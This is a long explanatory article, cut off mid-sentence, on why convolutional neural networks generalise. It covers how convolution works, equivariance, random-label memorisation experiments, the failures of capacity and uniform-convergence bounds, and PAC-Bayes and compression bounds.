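# Why Convolutional Networks Generalise: The Gap in the Theory and What Invariance Theorems Explain

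## Convolutional networks and the meaning of generalisation

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of the input. The input is usually an image, but the design also works for sound, text and video. Around 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an early form, the neocognitron, based on studies of the cat's visual cortex. By 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues were training CNNs to read handwritten digits. CNNs classify images outside their training data far more accurately than classical learning theory can explain. They are also more accurate on these images than networks without the convolutional structure, including networks that could compute the same functions.

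### What a convolutional layer computes

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid, often 3 by 3, of adjustable numbers that go by the name of weights. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. The sums form a new grid, the feature map. For an image $X$ and a filter $K$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

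$$Z_{i,j} = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} K_{k,l}\, X_{i+k-1,\,j+l-1}.$$

*Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes on the theory of deep learning, describes a vertical-edge filter whose three rows are each (1, 0, −1). Over a patch of uniform brightness, the left and right columns cancel and the sum is 0. If the left column of the patch has brightness 1 and the right column 0, the sum is 3. The feature map therefore shows where the image has vertical edges. Engineers used to design such filters by hand, but a CNN learns the weights during training.

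A colour image has three channels, which are grids of red, green and blue values. A 3 by 3 filter on it therefore has 27 weights, and the sum runs over all three channels. A layer usually has many filters. Each produces one feature map, and these maps become the channels of the next layer's input. The layer also adds a constant, the bias, to every entry of a map and then applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear map.

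A unit's receptive field is the patch of the original image that it depends on. Stacking layers enlarges it. With 3 by 3 filters, a unit in the second layer has a 5 by 5 receptive field, and a unit in the third has a 7 by 7 one.

The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between one sum and the next. With a stride of 1 and a one-pixel border of zeros around the image (padding), a 32 by 32 image yields a 32 by 32 map. A stride of 2 yields a 16 by 16 map. Pooling also shrinks maps. Max-pooling with a 2 by 2 window and a stride of 2 keeps only the largest number in each block of four, so the map still shows that an edge was there but no longer exactly where. Global average pooling replaces a whole map by its mean. The last layers, often fully connected, turn what remains into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

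Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's scores on the training images are from the correct labels, and gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights $w$ by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$ fastest:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of images. Because a filter weight acts at every position, its gradient is a sum over positions:

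$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial K_{k,l}} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_{i,j}}\, X_{i+k-1,\,j+l-1}.$$

On a 32 by 32 map, a single image contributes 1,024 terms to the update of one weight.

### Full, local and shared connections

*Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) compares convolutional layers with the alternatives in one dimension. Without the bias and nonlinearity, each layer computes $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$ from inputs $x_j$. In a fully connected layer, every weight $w_{ij}$ is free. In a locally connected layer, $w_{ij} = 0$ unless positions $i$ and $j$ are within half a filter's width of each other, a restriction called locality. A convolutional layer has the same restriction, and its $w_{ij}$ also depends only on the difference $i-j$, so every position uses the same weights, which is called weight sharing.

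The effect on size is large. One example is a layer that turns a 32 by 32 colour image (3,072 numbers) into 64 feature maps of the same height and width (65,536 numbers), using 3 by 3 filters if it has filters.

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters | The same layer on a 64 by 64 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | (27 + 1) × 64 | 1,792 | 1,792 |
| Locally connected | (27 + 1) × 65,536 | about 1.8 million | about 7.3 million |
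| Fully connected | (3,072 + 1) × 65,536 | about 201 million | about 3.2 billion |

The 1 in each bracket is the bias. Locality cuts the parameter count by a factor of about 110, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions. Doubling the side of the image multiplies the fully connected count by sixteen. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) describes this fourth-power growth for whole networks. The reduction is smaller for complete CNNs, since many end in fully connected layers whose size depends on the image.

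### Equivariance and invariance

Weight sharing has a second consequence, and the theorems about convolutional networks mostly concern this one. A function $f$ is *equivariant* under a set of transformations if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding, predictable way: for every input $x$ and every transformation $g$ in the set,

$$f(g x) = g' f(x),$$

where $g'$ is the transformation of outputs that corresponds to $g$. It is *invariant* if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, $f(gx) = f(x)$.

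A short cyclic signal, whose last entry is followed by its first, shows both equivariance and invariance without edge effects. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0) and the filter is (1, 1), which adds each entry to its right-hand neighbour. The output is (0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0). If the input shifts one place to the right, to (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0), the output also shifts one place to the right, to (0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0), because the convolution is equivariant. The maximum of the output is 3 in both cases, so the convolution followed by a maximum over all positions is invariant.

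The same holds for any signal and any weights. If $z_i = \sum_k w_k x_{i+k-1}$, with indices that wrap around, then replacing each $x_i$ by $x_{i-s}$ replaces each $z_i$ by $z_{i-s}$. A bias and a ReLU preserve this property if they are the same at every position, but weights that differ between positions break it. For example, if a locally connected layer uses (1, 1) at the first three positions and (0, 0) at the others, its output is (0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0) on the original signal and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) on the shifted signal, so the maximum falls from 3 to 1.

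Padding breaks exact equivariance near the edges of real images, and a stride greater than one breaks it for most shifts. Invariance alone also does not show that a network can recognise images, since a function that outputs 3 for every input is perfectly invariant but cannot tell any two images apart.

### Training error, test error and the gap

Learning theory treats the training examples as independent draws from some probability distribution $P$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The *training error* of a classifier $h$ is the fraction of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its error on new draws, which matters in practice, is the probability under $P$ that $h(x) \neq y$. Because $P$ is unknown, researchers estimate this probability with the *test error*, the fraction of examples kept out of training that $h$ gets wrong. The estimate is good when the test set is large.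 CIFAR-10, which many experiments in this field use, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour and belonging to one of ten classes. For a classifier that is wrong 14% of the time, 10,000 test images give a standard error of about a third of a percentage point.

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. For example, random guessing on ten balanced classes has a gap near zero and an error of 90%. But when a network fits its training data perfectly, the gap equals the error on new data, and much of the theory concerns such networks.

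All this assumes that the new data are separate from the old and come from the same distribution, but in practice this assumption often fails. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) examined 127 studies of networks that classify photographs of the mouth. Only 13 explicitly reported dividing the data by patient, so that no patient's pictures could appear in both the training and the test set, and only 11 tested the model on data from elsewhere. The theorems about generalisation concern the easier case of fresh draws from the same source.

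*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, define it precisely for a given learning algorithm, class of distributions, target error $\varepsilon$ and permitted chance of failure $\delta$. It is the smallest $n$ such that, for every distribution in the class, training on $n$ examples gives an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability is over the random draw of training examples and any randomness in the algorithm, such as its starting weights. Sample complexity is therefore defined for an algorithm and a class of distributions together, so a network has no sample complexity until its training method is specified.

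Training examples alone never determine which function to learn. Countless functions agree on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 but disagree on almost all other inputs. *Inductive bias* is whatever leads a learning procedure to some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm or a penalty on large weights.

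### The record and the puzzle

The modern standing of CNNs dates from the 2012 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in its annual contest programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. A program made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had an error rate of 16.4%, while the next best team had 26.2%, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The Toronto group's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million images, or about 46 parameters per image. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, against roughly 5% for a trained human, according to *Introduction to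 Computer Vision* (2026).

Transformers, networks in which each part of an image can draw on every other part, have since replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). CNNs are still used where data are scarce or hardware is limited. Of the 127 oral-cancer studies, 64 used networks from one convolutional family, ResNet. In *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation*, Bayer, Bhat and Maier (2026) trained four networks to outline organs on 144 CT scans. The convolutional network scored 0.945 on a measure of overlap whose maximum is 1, and the best of three transformer hybrids scored 0.934, a difference they consider too small to support a general conclusion. YOLO26, an object detector released in January 2026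 for devices without graphics processors, is still mainly convolutional, with a few transformer-style attention blocks, according to Hidayatullah and Tubagus's analysis of its source code in *YOLO26* (2026). *DINOv3* (2025) presents convolutional networks for devices with limited resources that learned from a transformer with seven billion parameters.

The record raises two questions. Why does a network generalise at all when it has enough capacity to memorise its training data? And why does a convolutional network generalise better than a fully connected one that can compute the same functions?

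Classical statistics gives good reason to worry about memorisation, since a model with many more parameters than training examples can fit the noise in its data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for every training image, and they trained it without data augmentation or weight decay, two common guards against overfitting. The network fitted every training label, even when they replaced the true labels with random ones. When trained on the true labels, it still classified 85.75% of the test images correctly.

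A fully connected network in the same experiments had 1,735,178 parameters, about 5% more than Inception. It also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 52.39% on the test images. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore 48 percentage points, compared with 14 for Inception. Inception differs from a plain fully connected network in more than its convolutions, so this comparison does not isolate their effect. Neyshabur came closer to isolating it by keeping one layout and changing only the connections. After 400 passes through CIFAR-10, a deep convolutional network had a test accuracy of 88.8%, its locally connected counterpart 86.1% and its fully connected counterpart 64.8%.

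The fully connected network can compute the same function as the convolutional one if the right weights are set to zero and the right groups of the others are made equal. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) devised an exact translation of this kind in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*. Their small CNN reached a test accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, and its fully connected translation gives identical outputs. When they trained a fully connected network of that same architecture from an ordinary random initialisation, it reached about 55%, even though weights that generalise better existed for that architecture.

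Practitioners usually answer that CNNs have a better inductive bias. Li and colleagues explain that this usually means convolution matches the structure of images, so a CNN can fit them with far fewer parameters, and models with fewer parameters generalise better. They object that no one had made this intuition rigorous, and that it can't be made rigorous by considering only which functions a network can represent, because a fully connected network can represent every function a CNN can. The explanation has to involve the architecture and the training algorithm together, and the mathematics of how deep networks train is poorly understood. Six years later, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, still called the interaction between architecture and training algorithm "a mystery".

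## Why measures of capacity fail to explain generalisation

Classical learning theory explains good performance on new data by limits on what the model can fit. If a class of functions is too small to fit arbitrary data, a function in that class that fits the training set has probably captured a real pattern. The guarantees based on this idea are vacuous for networks with more weights than training images. Researchers have had limited success in improving them by measuring the trained network instead of the whole class.

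### The classical argument

Suppose someone fixes a classifier $h$ before seeing any training data. Its mistakes on $n$ independent examples then behave like tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error $\hat e(h)$ differs from its true error $e(h)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This bound does not apply to a trained network, because the algorithm chose the network for doing well on the same examples, and among many candidates some do well by luck.

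The classical remedy is to require that the two errors be close for every classifier in the class $\mathcal H$ at once. Theorists call this property uniform convergence. If $\mathcal H$ has $M$ members, their chances of failure add up, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|e(h)-\hat e(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal H.$$

With 1,000 classifiers, 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.01. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the reasoning that rests on such bounds. In outline:

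1. The training examples and the new examples are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The choice of class does not depend on the training data, and the capacity of the class is small compared with $n$.
3. So, with high probability, every member's training error is close to its true error.
4. Training finds a member with a low training error.
5. So that member probably has a low true error.

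Most useful classes are infinite, so they need a measure other than $M$. For classifiers with two labels, the standard one is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class *shatters* a set of $k$ points if, for each of the $2^k$ ways to label them, some member produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter the corners of a triangle, but no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. Lines can't shatter any other set of four points either, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that uniform convergence holds for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The bound on the gap shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For neural networks, $d$ grows with the number of weights.

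Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits coin flips. Each input $x_i$ receives an independent random sign $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, and the class scores as well as its best-matching member does. The complexity is the average of this score over all draws of the signs:

$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal H) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal H}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

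If the outputs are also $\pm 1$, a class that can match every pattern of signs scores 1, and a single fixed classifier scores 0. The score depends on the inputs but not on their true labels.

Step 2 fails for the small Inception network from the previous section. Its 1,649,402 weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow at most $2^{32 \times 1{,}649{,}402}$ different settings. With that number as $M$ and 50,000 images, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 19 on the generalisation gap, or 1,900 percentage points. This limit is true but uninformative, because the gap cannot exceed 100 percentage points. In principle, capacity could still explain generalisation if gradient descent reached only a small and simple part of the class, so that the *effective* capacity was low.

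### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested effective capacity directly, by giving networks data with nothing to learn. On CIFAR-10 they trained the small Inception, a small version of AlexNet (the Toronto group's 2012 network) and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. On ImageNet they trained the full-size Inception V3. They left the training settings unchanged and corrupted the data in several ways:

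- They replaced each label, with probability $p$, by a class chosen at random, and in the extreme case replaced all of them.
- They shuffled the pixels, with one permutation for all images or a new one for each image.
- They replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

Inception fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly under all these corruptions. The table gives the results for fully random labels, and test accuracy on the true labels with and without explicit regularisers, the standard methods for reducing overfitting.

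| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 89.05% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.82% | 81.22% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 99.34% | 50.39% | 50.51% |
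| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.20% | 77.84% | 59.80% |

After training on random labels, every network performed at chance on the test images. With partly random labels, Inception still reached zero training error, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ approached 1. It therefore learned from the signal that remained while memorising the random labels. Zhang and colleagues report that random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, which a forum essay, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, gives as 1.5 to 3.5.

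The regularisers were data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, on ImageNet only, dropout (switching off random units during training). Removing all of them lowered Inception's accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, where restoring augmentation alone recovered 13 of those 18 points. The regularisers therefore help, but most of the accuracy remains without them. They also do not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on, although the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

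The paper also proves that memorising takes few weights. A two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, and places the threshold of one hidden unit just below each of them. Each unit is then active only for its own input and those further along the line. One can therefore set the output weights in order along the line, using each to give its own input the required output without changing the earlier outputs.

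### What the experiment excludes

Inception had a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points when trained on true labels and 90 when trained on random labels. The architecture, algorithm and images were the same in both runs, so any valid bound on the gap that depends only on these three must be at least 90 points in both cases. Such a bound can't explain why the gap on true labels was only 14 points.

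Networks trained by gradient descent can memorise random labels, so neither the VC dimension nor the Rademacher complexity of the whole class can explain why they generalise. Counting only the functions that gradient descent can reach does not help, because these include the memorising functions. Uniform stability fails too, because it also ignores the actual labels. It is the largest change in a model's loss on any example when one training example is replaced, in the worst case over all data sets.

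Measures that differ between the two trained networks are not ruled out. These include the size of the trained weights, the margin (how far the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest) and weaker kinds of stability that take the data into account. Zhang and colleagues note that the weakest kind of stability is equivalent to bounding the generalisation gap itself, and has been difficult to use. They also warn that smaller weights do not always mean better generalisation. In a linear model of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm of the weights from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

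Theorists can still use uniform convergence with such measures. They divide the large class into nested subclasses, for instance by weight norm, prove a bound for each, and loosen each bound slightly so that all of them hold at once. The guarantee for a trained network then depends on the smallest subclass that contains it. If training on true labels produces smaller weights than training on random ones, the bound can be tighter for the network trained on true labels.

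### Uniform convergence on the functions that training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that perhaps no such subdivision is fine enough. They first computed existing bounds for five-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST one example at a time. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but two leading norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. The weights moved further from their starting values on larger training sets, which raised the bounds by more than the extra data lowered them. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

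They then built a problem in which uniform convergence fails even on the smallest class that could be useful, the functions the algorithm actually outputs. To define this class, one may discard any collection of training sets whose total probability is at most $\delta$ and keep only the functions learned from the rest.

Each input in their example has two parts. The short part is $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The long part $x_2$ is Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier $h(x) = w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$ starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example, which gives

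$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_i y_i\, x_2^{(i)}.$$

The classifier is right when $y\,h(x)$ is positive. The short part always contributes $2n \cdot 2\|u\|^2 = 4$ to this value. On a new example, the noise is almost perpendicular to $w_2$ and adds a fluctuation with a standard deviation of only about 1 if $D = 1{,}000\,n$, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32 and brings the total to about 36. If we flip the sign of that noise, the total becomes about $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier is wrong.

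So a classifier trained on a data set $S$ gets almost every new example right and every example in $S'$ wrong, where $S'$ is $S$ with its noise negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as probable as $S$. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but if $\delta \le 1/4$, some pair $S$ and $S'$ must remain. The bound must then hold for the classifier trained on $S$ when it is tested on $S'$, where its error is 1 although its true error is below $\varepsilon$. The bound is therefore at least $1-\varepsilon$, while the actual generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

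Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on new points was low. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with tiny irregularities around the training data, which weaken uniform convergence bounds but rarely affect how the network classifies new points.

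The result does not cover training with explicit regularisation, and it applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be above or below the true error. In the example, the classifier does worse on $S'$ than on new data, so the bound fails only in the harmless direction. The result would not apply to a one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

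Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply the method to a stand-in for the trained model. For a surrogate $Q$, the expected gap of the learned classifier $h$ is the sum of three expected differences:

$$[e(h)-e(Q)] + [e(Q)-\hat e(Q)] + [\hat e(Q)-\hat e(h)].$$

Uniform convergence controls the middle term, and other arguments must control the rest. In linear regression, the surrogate is the solution the same method would have found with noiseless training labels. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead considers only models that fit the training data exactly and have a limited norm. It proves that, for linear regression with Gaussian data, uniform convergence over this class can explain good generalisation. By contrast, *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) gives a linear problem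 in which a common type of margin bound stays above a fixed constant about half the time, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin.

These replies refute the claim that uniform convergence is useless for models that fit their data perfectly, but they do not give a tight bound for an ordinary deep network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) observes that they need either a surrogate or a restricted setting.

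A more general obstacle applies whatever the method of proof. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers estimates of the true error that use only the training set, the learned function and the class. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, every such estimate is wrong by about $1/8$ or more for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. This is because two combinations can produce the same training set and learned function but have different true errors. Taking the algorithm into account helps only partly, because if an algorithm learns a rich enough set of functions well, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution.

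To avoid this problem, a theory has to assume something about the data. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, who helped develop the surrogate method, told Communications of the ACM that theories which ignore the details of the data cannot explain deep learning in practice. She thinks a satisfactory theory has to lie between such theories and the error on held-out data, which is precise but explains nothing.

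### Convolution in norm-based bounds

For images, one natural assumption is that a shifted cat is still a cat. The usual bounds for convolutional networks make no use of it. They exploit the small size of the filters instead. Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019), in *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, proved that with high probability

$$e(f) \le \hat e_\gamma(f) + \tilde O\left(\frac{B\,\Psi\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right), \qquad \Psi = q\sum_{\text{conv}}\sqrt{b_l} + \sum_{\text{full}}\sqrt{s_l},$$

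$$R = \prod_l \|W_l\|_2 \left(\sum_l \frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

$\hat e_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by less than the margin $\gamma$, and $B$ is the largest length of an input. The bound depends on the architecture through $\Psi$, where $q$ is the side of a filter, $b_l$ is the number of output channels of a convolutional layer, and $s_l$ is the number of non-zero weights per unit in a fully connected layer. It depends on the trained weights through the spectral complexity $R$. $W_l$ is the full matrix of layer $l$, its spectral norm $\|W_l\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, and $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

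The image size does not appear in $\Psi$, whereas an earlier bound for fully connected layers grew with the width of the layers. The image size can still affect the bound through $R$, because the full matrix of a convolutional layer contains a copy of the filter for every position. Pitas and colleagues exclude this effect by assuming that the ratio inside the sum stays constant.

For AlexNet and the 16-layer network VGG-16, Pitas and colleagues put the last term of the bound at about $10^{2.5}/\sqrt n$ in a best case where $R$ and $\gamma$ are about 1. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the term is about 0.28, compared with 8.8 for VGG-16 under the earlier bound. VGG-16 cannot reach this best case because the ratio inside the sum is never below 1, so sixteen layers with spectral norm 1 already give $R \ge 4$ and a bound of about 1.1. If every layer could stretch its input by a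 factor of two, the product of norms alone would be 65,536. For trained networks, they report that the bound is vacuous by several orders of magnitude.

Pitas and colleagues also derived a bound for locally connected networks. It matches the convolutional bound up to logarithmic factors, so the analysis shows no benefit from weight sharing. To test whether spectral complexity reflects invariance in practice, they trained a small CNN on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and then on sets in which randomly shifted or warped copies of the first half replaced the second half. At equal values of $R/\gamma$, the generalisation gap was smaller on the altered sets, and smallest on the shifted one. The measure therefore omits something that affects the gap, which they identify as the network's invariance. However, they used a single convolutional architecture, so the experiment does not separate the effect of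 convolution from that of the easier data.

Galanti, Xu and colleagues, in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, removed the dependence on copies of the filter by multiplying the norms of the filters themselves. Their bound also holds without weight sharing. For small CNNs trained on MNIST with weight decay, it was close to 1, far below several other bounds, but an error bound of 1 is still uninformative. They infer that sparse connections, not shared weights, are critical to generalisation. The bound alone is not enough to show this, because two architectures can have the same upper bound and different errors. Neyshabur's experiment is better evidence, because local connections accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

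Other bounds count parameters and so avoid the product of norms. Zhou and Feng (2018), in *Understanding Generalization and Optimization Performance of Deep CNNs*, proved such a bound for networks with sigmoid units. It depends only logarithmically on the size of the weights, rises with filter size, and falls with stride and pooling. Its main factor is $\sqrt{\theta/2n}$, where $\theta$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of training examples. For a network with as many parameters as the small Inception, this factor is already about 4 on CIFAR-10. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, still described the standard norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins". Some other methods give informative bounds, usually for a compressed or randomised version of the network.

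### Measures that change when performance does not

A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly, so many researchers use these quantities as relative measures. In a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in 2020, however, many of the measures were negatively correlated with generalisation. Galanti and colleagues suspect that the choice of loss was responsible, because the networks in that comparison were trained with cross-entropy, which keeps increasing the size of the weights after the network has fitted every label.

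*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) tests whether capacity measures stay stable when the training recipe changes slightly. Its main example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With ordinary SGD and momentum, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common variant of gradient descent, at the same learning rate of 0.01, it was near $10^{-1}$ and both rose and fell as the training set grew. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three recipes.

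The path norm was just as unstable in other tests. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it kept rising after the network had fitted every training label. When Zhang and Louis corrupted more and more of the labels, it rose at one learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten. A PAC-Bayes measure, which compares the trained weights with a distribution chosen before training, was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and the much harder CIFAR-10.

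Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should change with the optimiser when different optimisers find different functions. But they prove that, in networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce identical functions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. Any measure of raw weight size then differs between the schedules, although the test error is the same. Parameter counts passed their stability test, but a parameter count does not depend on training, so it is the same whether a network has learned or has memorised random labels.

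## Bounds that give informative numbers, and whether they explain anything

The random-label experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular weights that training found. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how much random noise those weights tolerate, and compression bounds depend on how many bits it takes to describe them. Both ideas predate the experiment, and a commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* points out that a standard textbook covered PAC-Bayes in 2014, two years earlier. But nobody had yet obtained an informative number for a network with more parameters than training examples.

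### Noise in the weights

A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior $P$, a probability distribution over weight settings that one fixes before seeing the data. After training, one chooses a second distribution $Q$, usually a cloud of Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The bound concerns a randomised network that draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true error $e(Q)$ and training error $\hat e(Q)$ satisfy

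$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with variance $\lambda$ around the starting weights $w_i^0$, and $Q$ has variance $s_i$ around each trained weight $w_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac12 \sum_i \left( \frac{(w_i - w_i^0)^2}{\lambda} + \frac{s_i}{\lambda} - 1 + \ln\frac{\lambda}{s_i} \right).$$

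A weight adds nothing to this sum if training has not moved it and it tolerates noise as wide as the prior's. It adds more the further it has moved and the more precisely it has to be set. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small divergence if most of them hardly matter.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative bounds for networks of this size. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images. Then they ran gradient descent again, adjusting the weights and the width of the noise to minimise the bound. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the noise raised the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the divergence was 5,144. The formula above gives a bound of about 24%, and a tighter form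 of the same inequality gives 16.1%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%.

Training on random labels raised the divergence to 201,131 and the bound to more than 100%. PAC-Bayes therefore separates learning from memorising. The bounds for true labels are still loose, since the error on held-out data was about 3%, and they apply to the noisy network rather than the one SGD produced.

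These bounds are loose partly because different weights can represent the same function. Doubling the weights entering a ReLU unit and halving those leaving it changes the divergence but not the function the network computes. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, devised an algorithm that finds the rescaling with the smallest divergence. It typically cut the divergence by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, for fully connected networks on MNIST and a CNN on CIFAR-10, and made some vacuous bounds informative. This partly addresses the dependence on raw weight size that Zhang and Louis criticised.

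### Bits in the description

The classical bound for $M$ classifiers gives each of them an equal share of the permitted chance of failure. One can instead give some classifiers larger shares, provided one fixes the shares in advance. If classifier $h$ has share $P(h)$, the bound becomes

$$e(h) \le \hat e(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Compression bounds assign a larger weight $P(h)$ to classifiers with shorter descriptions. For a network $h$ that takes $\ell$ bits to describe, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $\ell \ln 2 + 2\ln \ell$, where the second term accounts for encoding the length.

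Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed LeNet-5, a small CNN, to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,040 bits, on MNIST. With 60,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is

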